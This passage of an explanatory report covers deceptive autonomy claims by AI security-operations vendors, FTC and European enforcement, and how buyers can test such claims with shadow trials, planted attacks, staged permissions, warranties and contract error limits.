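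The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, involving Air AI, Growth Cave and Workado. Growth Cave allegedly misrepresented its AI software. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text, but the FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. Its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. A security vendor makes the same kind of mistake if it tests an agent on phishing emails and advertises the result for all alerts.

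In another case about claims to businesses, the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms over advertising services that supposedly used AI to listen to people. According to PPC Land, Cox's parent company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other firms $25,000 each, without admitting the allegations. The FTC can therefore obtain money through a settlement even where it might struggle to win it in court.

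### Why the FTC reversed its Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC had objected that customers could use the tool to generate fake product reviews. It didn't accuse Rytr of lying about what the tool could do, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the FTC is retreating from policing AI claims.

In autumn 2024, Ferguson and Holyoak opposed the Rytr case but supported the complaint against Evolv. They objected that the FTC was punishing Rytr for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool. When the FTC set the Rytr order aside, it said that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The White House had told the agency in a plan to review earlier orders for such burdens.

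The reasoning in the Rytr reversal could help a vendor of AI penetration testing, since criminals might misuse its tool too. It would not protect a vendor that falsely claims its tool works without people. The FTC continued to pursue deceptive claims after the reversal, approving the Air AI settlement by a 2-0 vote.

The FTC's AI priorities also include chatbot safety. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, mainly to learn how they affect children. That inquiry is unlikely to help a company judge a SOC agent.

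### Competitors and shareholders

Competitors often know more than a regulator about which claims in their industry are false. In the United States, they can sue over false advertising that harms them, but they generally have to prove that the claim is false, not just that the vendor lacked evidence. They can also challenge a claim more cheaply through the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews advertising and publishes recommendations. Companies follow these recommendations voluntarily, but the division can refer a company to the FTC if it refuses.

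One of the division's 2025 decisions concerned Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot. Microsoft had advertised that between 67 and 75 percent of users said they were more productive. The division found that the supporting study measured how productive people felt, which was not good enough evidence that they were more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. The distinction also matters for security products, because the analysts at Oak Ridge slightly preferred the tools they performed worse with. A vendor that advertises "80 percent less investigation time" needs to measure that time instead of relying on analysts' impressions.

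Shareholders can sue if exaggerated claims inflated a company's stock price. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle one such suit, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Investors asked the court for preliminary approval of the settlement in April 2026. They had accused Evolv of overstating the scanner's effectiveness and improperly recording revenue from unpaid trials, so it isn't clear how much of the $15 million relates to the scanner.

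The amounts show how unevenly these remedies work:

| Case | Who could receive money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Evolv | Schools | None, but some could cancel |
| Shareholders and Evolv | Investors | $15 million |
| SEC and Presto | Nobody | None |
| FTC and Air AI | Customers | $50,000 |

Investors could recover millions over Evolv's claims, while schools that had relied on the same claims could at best stop paying. Many security startups are private and have no public shareholders to sue them. Their venture investors can sue for fraud, but may prefer to settle quietly because publicity would damage the company they own.

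The penalty matters less to a vendor than the customers it might lose, as in the earlier rule for when exaggeration is profitable. Air AI's $50,000 payment is about a quarter of one percent of what customers allegedly lost, which is too small to deter vendors on its own. But banning a company's owners from running the same business again is a real punishment.

### European and British rules

The EU directive on unfair commercial practices protects only consumers. Most AI security products are bought by organizations, so they fall under a less strict 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which protects companies.

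Under the 2006 directive, an advertisement is misleading if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches and therefore to affect their economic behavior or harm a competitor. A court or authority can stop it without proof of intent or actual loss. It can also order the advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The effect is similar to the American substantiation rule. Enforcement varies by country, and in Germany it depends largely on lawsuits by competitors and trade associations.

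Britain has similar regulations from 2008 that protect businesses from misleading marketing, with criminal penalties for serious cases. Its advertising code also covers advertisements aimed at companies and requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can't impose fines, but it publishes its rulings and can refer persistent offenders to government enforcers.

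Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. The power covers dealings with consumers, so a vendor that exaggerates the autonomy of a home antivirus program risks a far larger administrative fine than one that exaggerates the autonomy of a SOC agent sold to hospitals, although more people could be harmed if a hospital believes the claim.

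### A case against a cybersecurity vendor

None of the companies in these AI cases sold a SOC agent, an endpoint detection product or an AI penetration tester. But the FTC's authority extends to security software, and it has brought cases there over matters other than autonomy. In 2019 Office Depot and its supplier Support.com paid $35 million to settle charges that they used a free computer scan to persuade customers that their machines might be infected. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million over allegations that it sold customers' browsing data while promising to protect their privacy.

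The FTC would find it harder to show poor performance by a SOC agent than by Evolv's scanner. The stabbing in Utica was public, and the tester belonged to a state university that had to answer records requests. When an agent wrongly closes an alert, the customer may never notice, and a customer that discovers a resulting break-in has reasons to keep the details private. Logs that could prove the mistake may be gone by the time an investigator asks.

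Proving that the agent relied on people would be easier. The Presto order used staffing arrangements and internal messages as evidence, and a SOC vendor has similar records. An investigator could compare the number of verdicts the vendor's analysts changed with the number the vendor advertised as autonomous, without deciding whether any verdict was right. The vendor could defend itself if its advertisement clearly disclosed that its analysts review difficult cases. A disclosure in the contract would be a weaker defense, since the FTC judges what the advertisement led buyers to expect.

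A case about an approval gate would be slower and less certain than one about hidden workers, because a regulator would need to know what buyers understood. Suppose a vendor advertises "autonomous response", and customers can switch on automatic blocking but most leave it off. The claim may be literally true, because the product has the advertised ability. It becomes misleading if the vendor also suggests that customers commonly use automatic blocking, or hides the fact that its own engineers advise against it.

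### How much enforcement would help

The strongest reason for more enforcement is that buyers and investors can't obtain this evidence themselves. A school could not have read Evolv's exchanges with the tester, and an investor in Presto could not have read the company's internal messages. Enforcement also helps honest vendors, which otherwise lose sales to those that exaggerate.

Enforcement may make vendors vaguer instead of more honest. The law requires evidence for "closes 90 percent of phishing alerts without a person", but not for "transforms your SOC". A cautious lawyer might replace the first claim with the second, leaving buyers with nothing to test. That would hurt buyers, because precise claims are useful even when they are slightly too optimistic. Regulators can reduce this problem by considering what vague words imply in context, and buyers can help by giving no credit to claims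 without numbers.

Small companies may also struggle to pay for evidence, particularly if they change their AI models every few months. But the law doesn't require the same proof for every claim. A vendor that says its agent misses no more than 1 percent of attacks would need about 300 test attacks without a miss, and should repeat the test after a major change. Very little evidence is needed to claim that the agent summarizes alerts. A startup that can't afford the larger test can still advertise what it has measured, with the date and the product version.

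Evolv's experience suggests that a vendor can survive an order about its claims. NBC Chicago reported in 2024 that the company's website listed 1,000 school buildings with its scanners, and by 2026 the figure was more than 1,900. The order may still have slowed Evolv's growth, and sales don't show that the scanner works well. But schools that valued the scanner could keep buying it, which an FTC ban would have prevented.

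Enforcement is also slow. The last contracts covered by Evolv's settlement dated from June 2023, and the order came 17 months later. An AI SOC vendor might replace its underlying model several times in that period, so buyers would learn little about the current version from a finding about the old one. Claims about human involvement go out of date more slowly, because a vendor that quickly dropped the analysts who correct its agent would have to hire others or let quality fall.

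Regulators could do the most good with the least burden by concentrating on hidden human work. A vendor already has records of that work, so it could describe it truthfully without an expensive study. Requiring disclosure would not discourage anyone from building a more autonomous product, and a vendor whose software does work alone would benefit from the comparison with its competitors.

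## How a buyer can check an autonomy claim

Regulators usually act long after a sale, so a buyer has to check whether a product can work without human help before relying on it. The buyer needs a claim specific enough to test, a trial that could show the claim is false, and a contract that imposes a financial penalty on the vendor if it is.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

Anton Chuvakin's alternative to "50% faster investigations", a 7-minute average time to a verdict on hijacked accounts in Amazon's cloud, is a good starting point because it names a task, an environment and a measure. But it is only about speed. A product that closed every alert as harmless after one minute would easily beat it. Nor does it reveal whether the product may lock the account or whether the vendor's analysts wrote the verdict. A claim of autonomy has to cover these points too, as in this invented example:

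| What to specify | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Investigates threats" | Decides whether suspicious logins are attacks |
| Conditions | "Across your environment" | Ordinary employees' cloud accounts, with 90 days of login records |
| Error rates | "Highly accurate" | Misses at most 2% of attacks and flags at most 1% of harmless logins, at the same settings |
| Actions allowed | "Autonomous response" | Closes alerts and ends login sessions alone; asks before disabling an account |
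| Customer's work | "Frees your team" | About 20 approvals a day, with someone on duty at night |
| Vendor's work | Not mentioned | Vendor's analysts review 5% of verdicts and report the number monthly |

A vendor may reply, often correctly, that it can't promise error rates because they depend on the customer's data. The law firm CMS, summarizing guidance from Britain's NCSC, notes that an AI tool's decisions are often only as good as the data it receives. The vendor can still disclose the error rates it measured elsewhere, and the buyer can decide what error rate it would accept and test whether the tool meets it.

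### Running the trial

The buyer should first measure its own analysts' performance, including how long they take and how many planted attacks they miss. Gartner warns that companies with poor records of their current performance will struggle to measure any gain. The buyer should also write down the pass mark in advance, because after a few weeks of setup work it will be tempted to excuse a product that falls short.

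The product then runs alongside the analysts without authority to act. It reads the same alerts and records its verdicts, while the analysts handle every alert as before. The analysts shouldn't see its verdicts, since they might defer to them and make the product look more accurate than it is. When the product and an analyst disagree, someone else judges the case without knowing which verdict came from the product.

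De La Cruz and colleagues call this stage a "shadow-mode pilot" and list the evidence a company should have before going further, including audit logs, timings, costs and notes on false positives. They would stop if the product had excessive privileges, if logs were missing or if the company couldn't reverse the deployment. Their design covers only a tool that searches data, and they want separate rules for isolating devices or disabling accounts. They also warn managers not to use early test results to justify staff cuts.

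During the pilot, someone outside the SOC carries out harmless versions of real attacks without telling the analysts or the vendor when. Some attacks should be quiet, like the stolen account in the earlier example, and some should leave incomplete records. Threat detection engineer Chase Theodos told Help Net Security that AI SOC products do well when alerts are clean, the telemetry is complete and the attack follows a straight path, which many live incidents don't. The tester should also include legitimate activity that looks like an attack, such as logins by an employee who really is traveling.

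Customers of a managed service may need the vendor's permission to test it. *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, Sophos' service terms as of October 2026, requires customers to follow the company's penetration testing policy and excludes penetration tests from incident response. A buyer should ask before signing whether it may run unannounced tests.

People also need to judge a random sample of the alerts the product closed. The buyer should draw the sample, because a vendor could choose easy cases. This check is likely to find repeated mistakes, such as misclassifying activity from the company's backup software, but likely to miss rare ones, so the planted attacks are necessary too. If one closed alert in 10,000 was a real attack, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including it.

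Finally, the buyer logs every override, which is any case where a person changes a verdict or refuses an action. Each entry records the reason, the minutes spent and the person's employer. The vendor has to supply the entries for its own staff. A buyer who doubts those entries could send a burst of test alerts at night. If verdicts that normally take two minutes then take an hour, people may be writing them, although overloaded servers could cause the same delay.

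### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the product catches every planted attack. If its true miss rate is p, and the n attacks are independent, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. These are the exact bounds for a perfect score and for a single miss:

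| Planted attacks | Upper bound, none missed | Upper bound, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a product catches all twenty attacks in a trial, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but a product that misses 5 percent of attacks would also get a perfect score in 36 percent of such trials. To support a claim that the miss rate is under 1 percent, the buyer needs about 300 attacks without a miss, or about 473 if one miss is allowed.

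Strict tests also reject good products. A product that misses 0.5 percent of attacks, half the claimed limit, has a 22 percent chance of catching 300 in a row. Most buyers would do better to test a looser limit that they have the resources to check, then keep planting attacks after the purchase.

The attacks must really differ from one another. If a tester runs 15 techniques in 20 variants each, and the product catches either every variant of a technique or none, the 300 attacks count as only 15, and the upper bound is 18 percent.

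A month of real traffic seldom contains enough attacks to test an autonomy claim. At the rate Ndichu and colleagues report for one large SOC, a company with 1,000 alerts a day would see about three true attacks in 30 days. Even if the product caught all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent, and collecting 300 attacks would take more than eight years. The Reddit test used only one invented attack, so it could not have shown that the model was reliable even if the model had caught it. Tests on real traffic also fail to count any attack that both the product and the analysts miss.

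Real traffic is much better for measuring false alarms. The same month would include about 30,000 harmless alerts, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 1 percent to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The buyer would also see how much work the product creates for its staff. A vendor that offers a two-week trial can therefore prove that its product raises few false alarms and creates little work, but not that it is safe to run without supervision.

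Planted attacks may be easier to catch than real ones. Testers often use public tools whose traces vendors already know, and they have limited time, while a real intruder can wait for weeks and change methods after a failure. But a skilled tester may be harder to catch than criminals who send the same phishing email to thousands of companies. The bound from a test therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test. Replaying the company's own past incidents adds some realism, but the company can replay only the incidents that someone detected.

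### Widening authority one action at a time

A product that passes can start by taking a single type of action on its own. If the buyer grants several permissions at once and something goes wrong, the buyer will find it harder to tell which one to withdraw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the NCSC and other agencies, likewise recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases. The agencies advise companies to evaluate the agent continuously and to take authority back after failures, but let each company set the thresholds.

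The following table sorts common actions by how easily someone can undo them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email | Yes, in minutes | A late message |
| End a login session | Yes, the user logs in again | Unsaved work |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in minutes | Lost working time |
| Disable an account | Yes, if an administrator is available | Lost working time, or worse for an on-call surgeon |
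| Close an alert | Yes, while the logs exist | An intruder has had more time |
| Stop a program | Partly, by restarting it | Lost data and evidence from memory |
| Delete a file | Only with a copy | Permanent loss without one |
| Restore a system from backup | Often not fully | Changes made since the backup |

An action isn't safe to automate just because it can be reversed. Someone can reconnect an isolated hospital server in a minute, but patients may suffer before then. A buyer could let the product isolate laptops without approval but require approval for servers.

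The agencies' advice on approval is less clear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) tells companies to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", which, taken literally, includes quarantining an email. Yet it also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once "at machine speed", with human oversight of high-impact decisions. A workable compromise is to require approval for each type of action until the product has passed a test of it, and to keep requiring approval for irreversible actions. If waiting for approval would do more damage than the wrongful actions it prevents, as in the earlier account lockout example, the buyer has a good reason to stop requiring it sooner.

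A buyer can introduce each type of action in three stages. The product first recommends the action, then takes it after a short delay during which an analyst can cancel, and finally takes it immediately and reports it. Oliver Rochford told Help Net Security that credible vendors would build in circuit breakers, which halt a chain of automated responses when the AI's confidence drops. But an AI can be confident and wrong, so a fixed limit is useful too. If the product must stop and wait for approval after disabling five accounts in an hour, a faulty update can't lock out a whole department overnight. The buyer should also practice undoing each action, and repeat part of the trial whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

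### What warranties cover

A trial tests the product once, while a warranty could give the vendor a lasting reason to be honest. In theory, a vendor with a poor product can't afford to promise compensation because it would have to pay too often. Buyers could then recognize good products by their warranties, which would help solve the "market for lemons" problem.

In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore compared this theory with the terms of 15 security product warranties. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some costs of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million, but often had surprising exclusions. One monitoring company, for example, covered only attacks by advanced, persistent groups, although ordinary attacks are presumably easier to detect. Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred little risk to vendors, but that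 their small print was a useful guide to what the products could not do.

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), a later study of 14 publicly announced warranties, found some support for the theory. Endpoint products with a warranty had an average customer rating of 4.81 stars out of 5, compared with 4.46 for those without one. The difference is statistically significant across 13,600 ratings, but only five of the 31 products had a warranty, so a few popular vendors could account for it. Woods acknowledges that the ratings also reflect things like customer service.

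Sophos' *Breach Protection Warranty for MDR Complete* shows how narrow such a promise can be. It comes with the company's managed detection and response service. The headline limit is $1 million a year, but the terms reduce it considerably:

- Sophos pays only for ransomware that encrypts data and demands a ransom, so theft of data alone doesn't count.
- The limit is $1,000 per affected computer. If attackers encrypt 15 computers, the customer can get at most $15,000.
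- Nothing is payable for attacks in the first 60 days, on virtual desktops or through a computer that Sophos doesn't protect.
- The customer must have installed critical security updates within seven days and had a perfect score on Sophos' own health check.
- Sophos can cancel the warranty at any time with reasonable notice.

The backup conditions alone leave the warranty covering very little. Sophos pays only if the customer backed up its data routinely and still can't restore most of the lost data from a backup.

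The warranty also requires the customer to authorize Sophos to act without approval, either always or whenever Sophos can't reach the customer's contacts. This makes sense for Sophos, since a slow approval can let a small attack become a large one. But it also gives customers a reason to remove the approval step before testing whether that is safe. A buyer could keep approvals on for the first 60 days, when the warranty pays nothing anyway, and use that time for a trial.

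SentinelOne's *Breach Response Warranty* also covers some thefts of unencrypted data. The customer must report the breach within 48 hours of discovery, prove that it used the recommended settings and kept offline backups, and get SentinelOne to approve the costs in advance.

Few customers may ever collect on a vendor's warranty. The cyber insurer Coalition reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company hadn't paid any claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition, which sells insurance that a customer with a warranty might think unnecessary, calls this proof that such warranties are largely marketing. It could also mean that the product worked, that customers didn't bother to claim, or that the exclusions ruled out their claims.

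Warranties still have some value, but neither Sophos' nor SentinelOne's guarantees that the product can operate autonomously. If a product wrongly locks out a hundred employees, the customer gets nothing under either warranty.

### Paying for results and leaving when they are poor

Vendors can also tie their price to results. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Pricing Models Compared* describes fees based on resolved incidents or another outcome, but adds that this isn't standard yet. A vendor paid for each resolved incident gains by resolving as many as possible, and closing a real attack as harmless may count as a resolution. Securonix advertises a price based on "verified analyst-equivalent work performed", according to BriefGlance's *Securonix's AI Analyst 'Sam' Redefines SOC Value and Governance* (2026). This pays for the amount of work rather than its accuracy, so a buyer should ask who verifies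 the work and how.

Service guarantees often measure speed instead of accuracy. For its MDR Plus service, Sophos promises to respond to 90 percent of serious cases within 60 minutes. The 60 minutes start only when its staff classify a case as serious, so a real attack that they or the software dismiss never counts as late. Sophos owes a credit only if it misses the target in more than three months out of twelve, and the credit is the lesser of $5,000 and 5 percent of the previous billing cycle's fees. Sophos does state openly that its investigations combine human review with automation and that it doesn't guarantee to detect every threat.

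A contractual error limit would be closer to what the buyer needs. Suppose the contract allows the product to miss 5 percent of planted attacks, and the buyer plants ten a month. Judging each month separately would be unfair to the vendor, because a product that misses 5 percent on average would still miss at least one attack in 40 percent of months. The parties could instead agree that more than ten misses in a year of 120 attacks is a breach. A product that misses 5 percent would exceed ten misses by chance in about 4 percent of years, while one that misses 15 percent would do so in about 98 percent. The contract could require the vendor to pay a substantial refund for a breach.

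The buyer should attach the testable claim to the contract, because a standard clause may void anything a salesperson promised. The contract should also let the buyer leave without penalty if the product exceeds the error limit or the vendor conceals human work. Gartner recommends one-year subscriptions and advises companies not to tie the purchase to staff cuts. Staff cuts would make a short subscription less useful, because a company that has dismissed its night shift can't easily cancel the product that replaced it.

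For most buyers, an error limit with an exit right would be more useful than a warranty. The buyer can use it before an attack does any damage, and nobody has to prove which product was to blame. Its main weakness is that only customers with some bargaining power are likely to get one.

### Guidance for buyers

Official advice is mostly about control, not how to measure claims. According to the law firm CMS, the NCSC's guidance on intelligent security tools advises buyers to consider whether they would be more comfortable with a tool that informs a person's decision or one that is fully automated, and who would be responsible for a wrong decision. These are good questions to settle before a demonstration, when a buyer can still choose the less automated product without feeling left behind.

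In a newer blog post, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC advises companies to start small with AI agents and use them only for low-risk tasks. That would rule out much of what AI SOC vendors advertise. According to the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's page *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the NCSC also helped write the guidance of that name, which lists questions for security vendors about their AI. For tools that find software flaws, the NCSC recommends checking results with both AI and human review, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

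In October 2025, Gartner published questions for vendors of AI SOC agents. A summary by Prophet Security, which distributes the report, lists seven areas: fit for the intended use, how to measure outcomes, pricing, how the product helps analysts, the limits of its autonomy, integration, and governance. Prophet promotes the report with a forecast that 70 percent of SOCs will try AI agents but only 15 percent will see results.

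Gartner's main measure in that report is the average time to contain an attack. This is better than counting closed alerts, because it rewards a product for stopping intruders. But an attack that nobody detects has no containment time, so a product could improve its average by missing the slow, difficult cases. A buyer who uses this measure also needs the product's miss rate on planted attacks.

### Small buyers and shared trials

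A company with one security employee can't do most of this. It has nobody to plant 300 attacks, no second analyst to judge disputed cases and little chance of changing a large vendor's contract. Gartner says small teams have trouble justifying the cost of AI SOC agents and suggests managed services as an alternative. A managed service takes over the daily work, but the company is no better able to check the provider's verdicts.

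Such a company can still ask for the six items in a testable claim, start with a product that only recommends, and sign a one-year contract. It can also plant a handful of attacks. If the product catches all ten of ten planted attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, but a product that misses three of the ten is clearly not ready to work alone.

Small buyers could learn much more by pooling their tests. If 30 companies each planted ten different attacks against the same product and it caught them all, the group would have 300 catches without a miss. That result would describe the product's average performance across the group, so a company with unusual software would still need to look at its own ten results. An industry association, an insurer or a managed service provider that isn't selling the product could hire the testers and compare the results.

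Companies have been reluctant to pool information about how well their security products work because it is commercially sensitive, as Woods and Moore note. Planted attacks avoid much of this problem because a company can report that a product missed a test without revealing a real break-in. A group of companies sharing results would still need permission from any vendor whose license forbids publishing them, and would have to agree in advance to publish failures as well as successes. The group would also have to repeat a smaller set of attacks after each major update, but 30 companies could do this by running one attack each.
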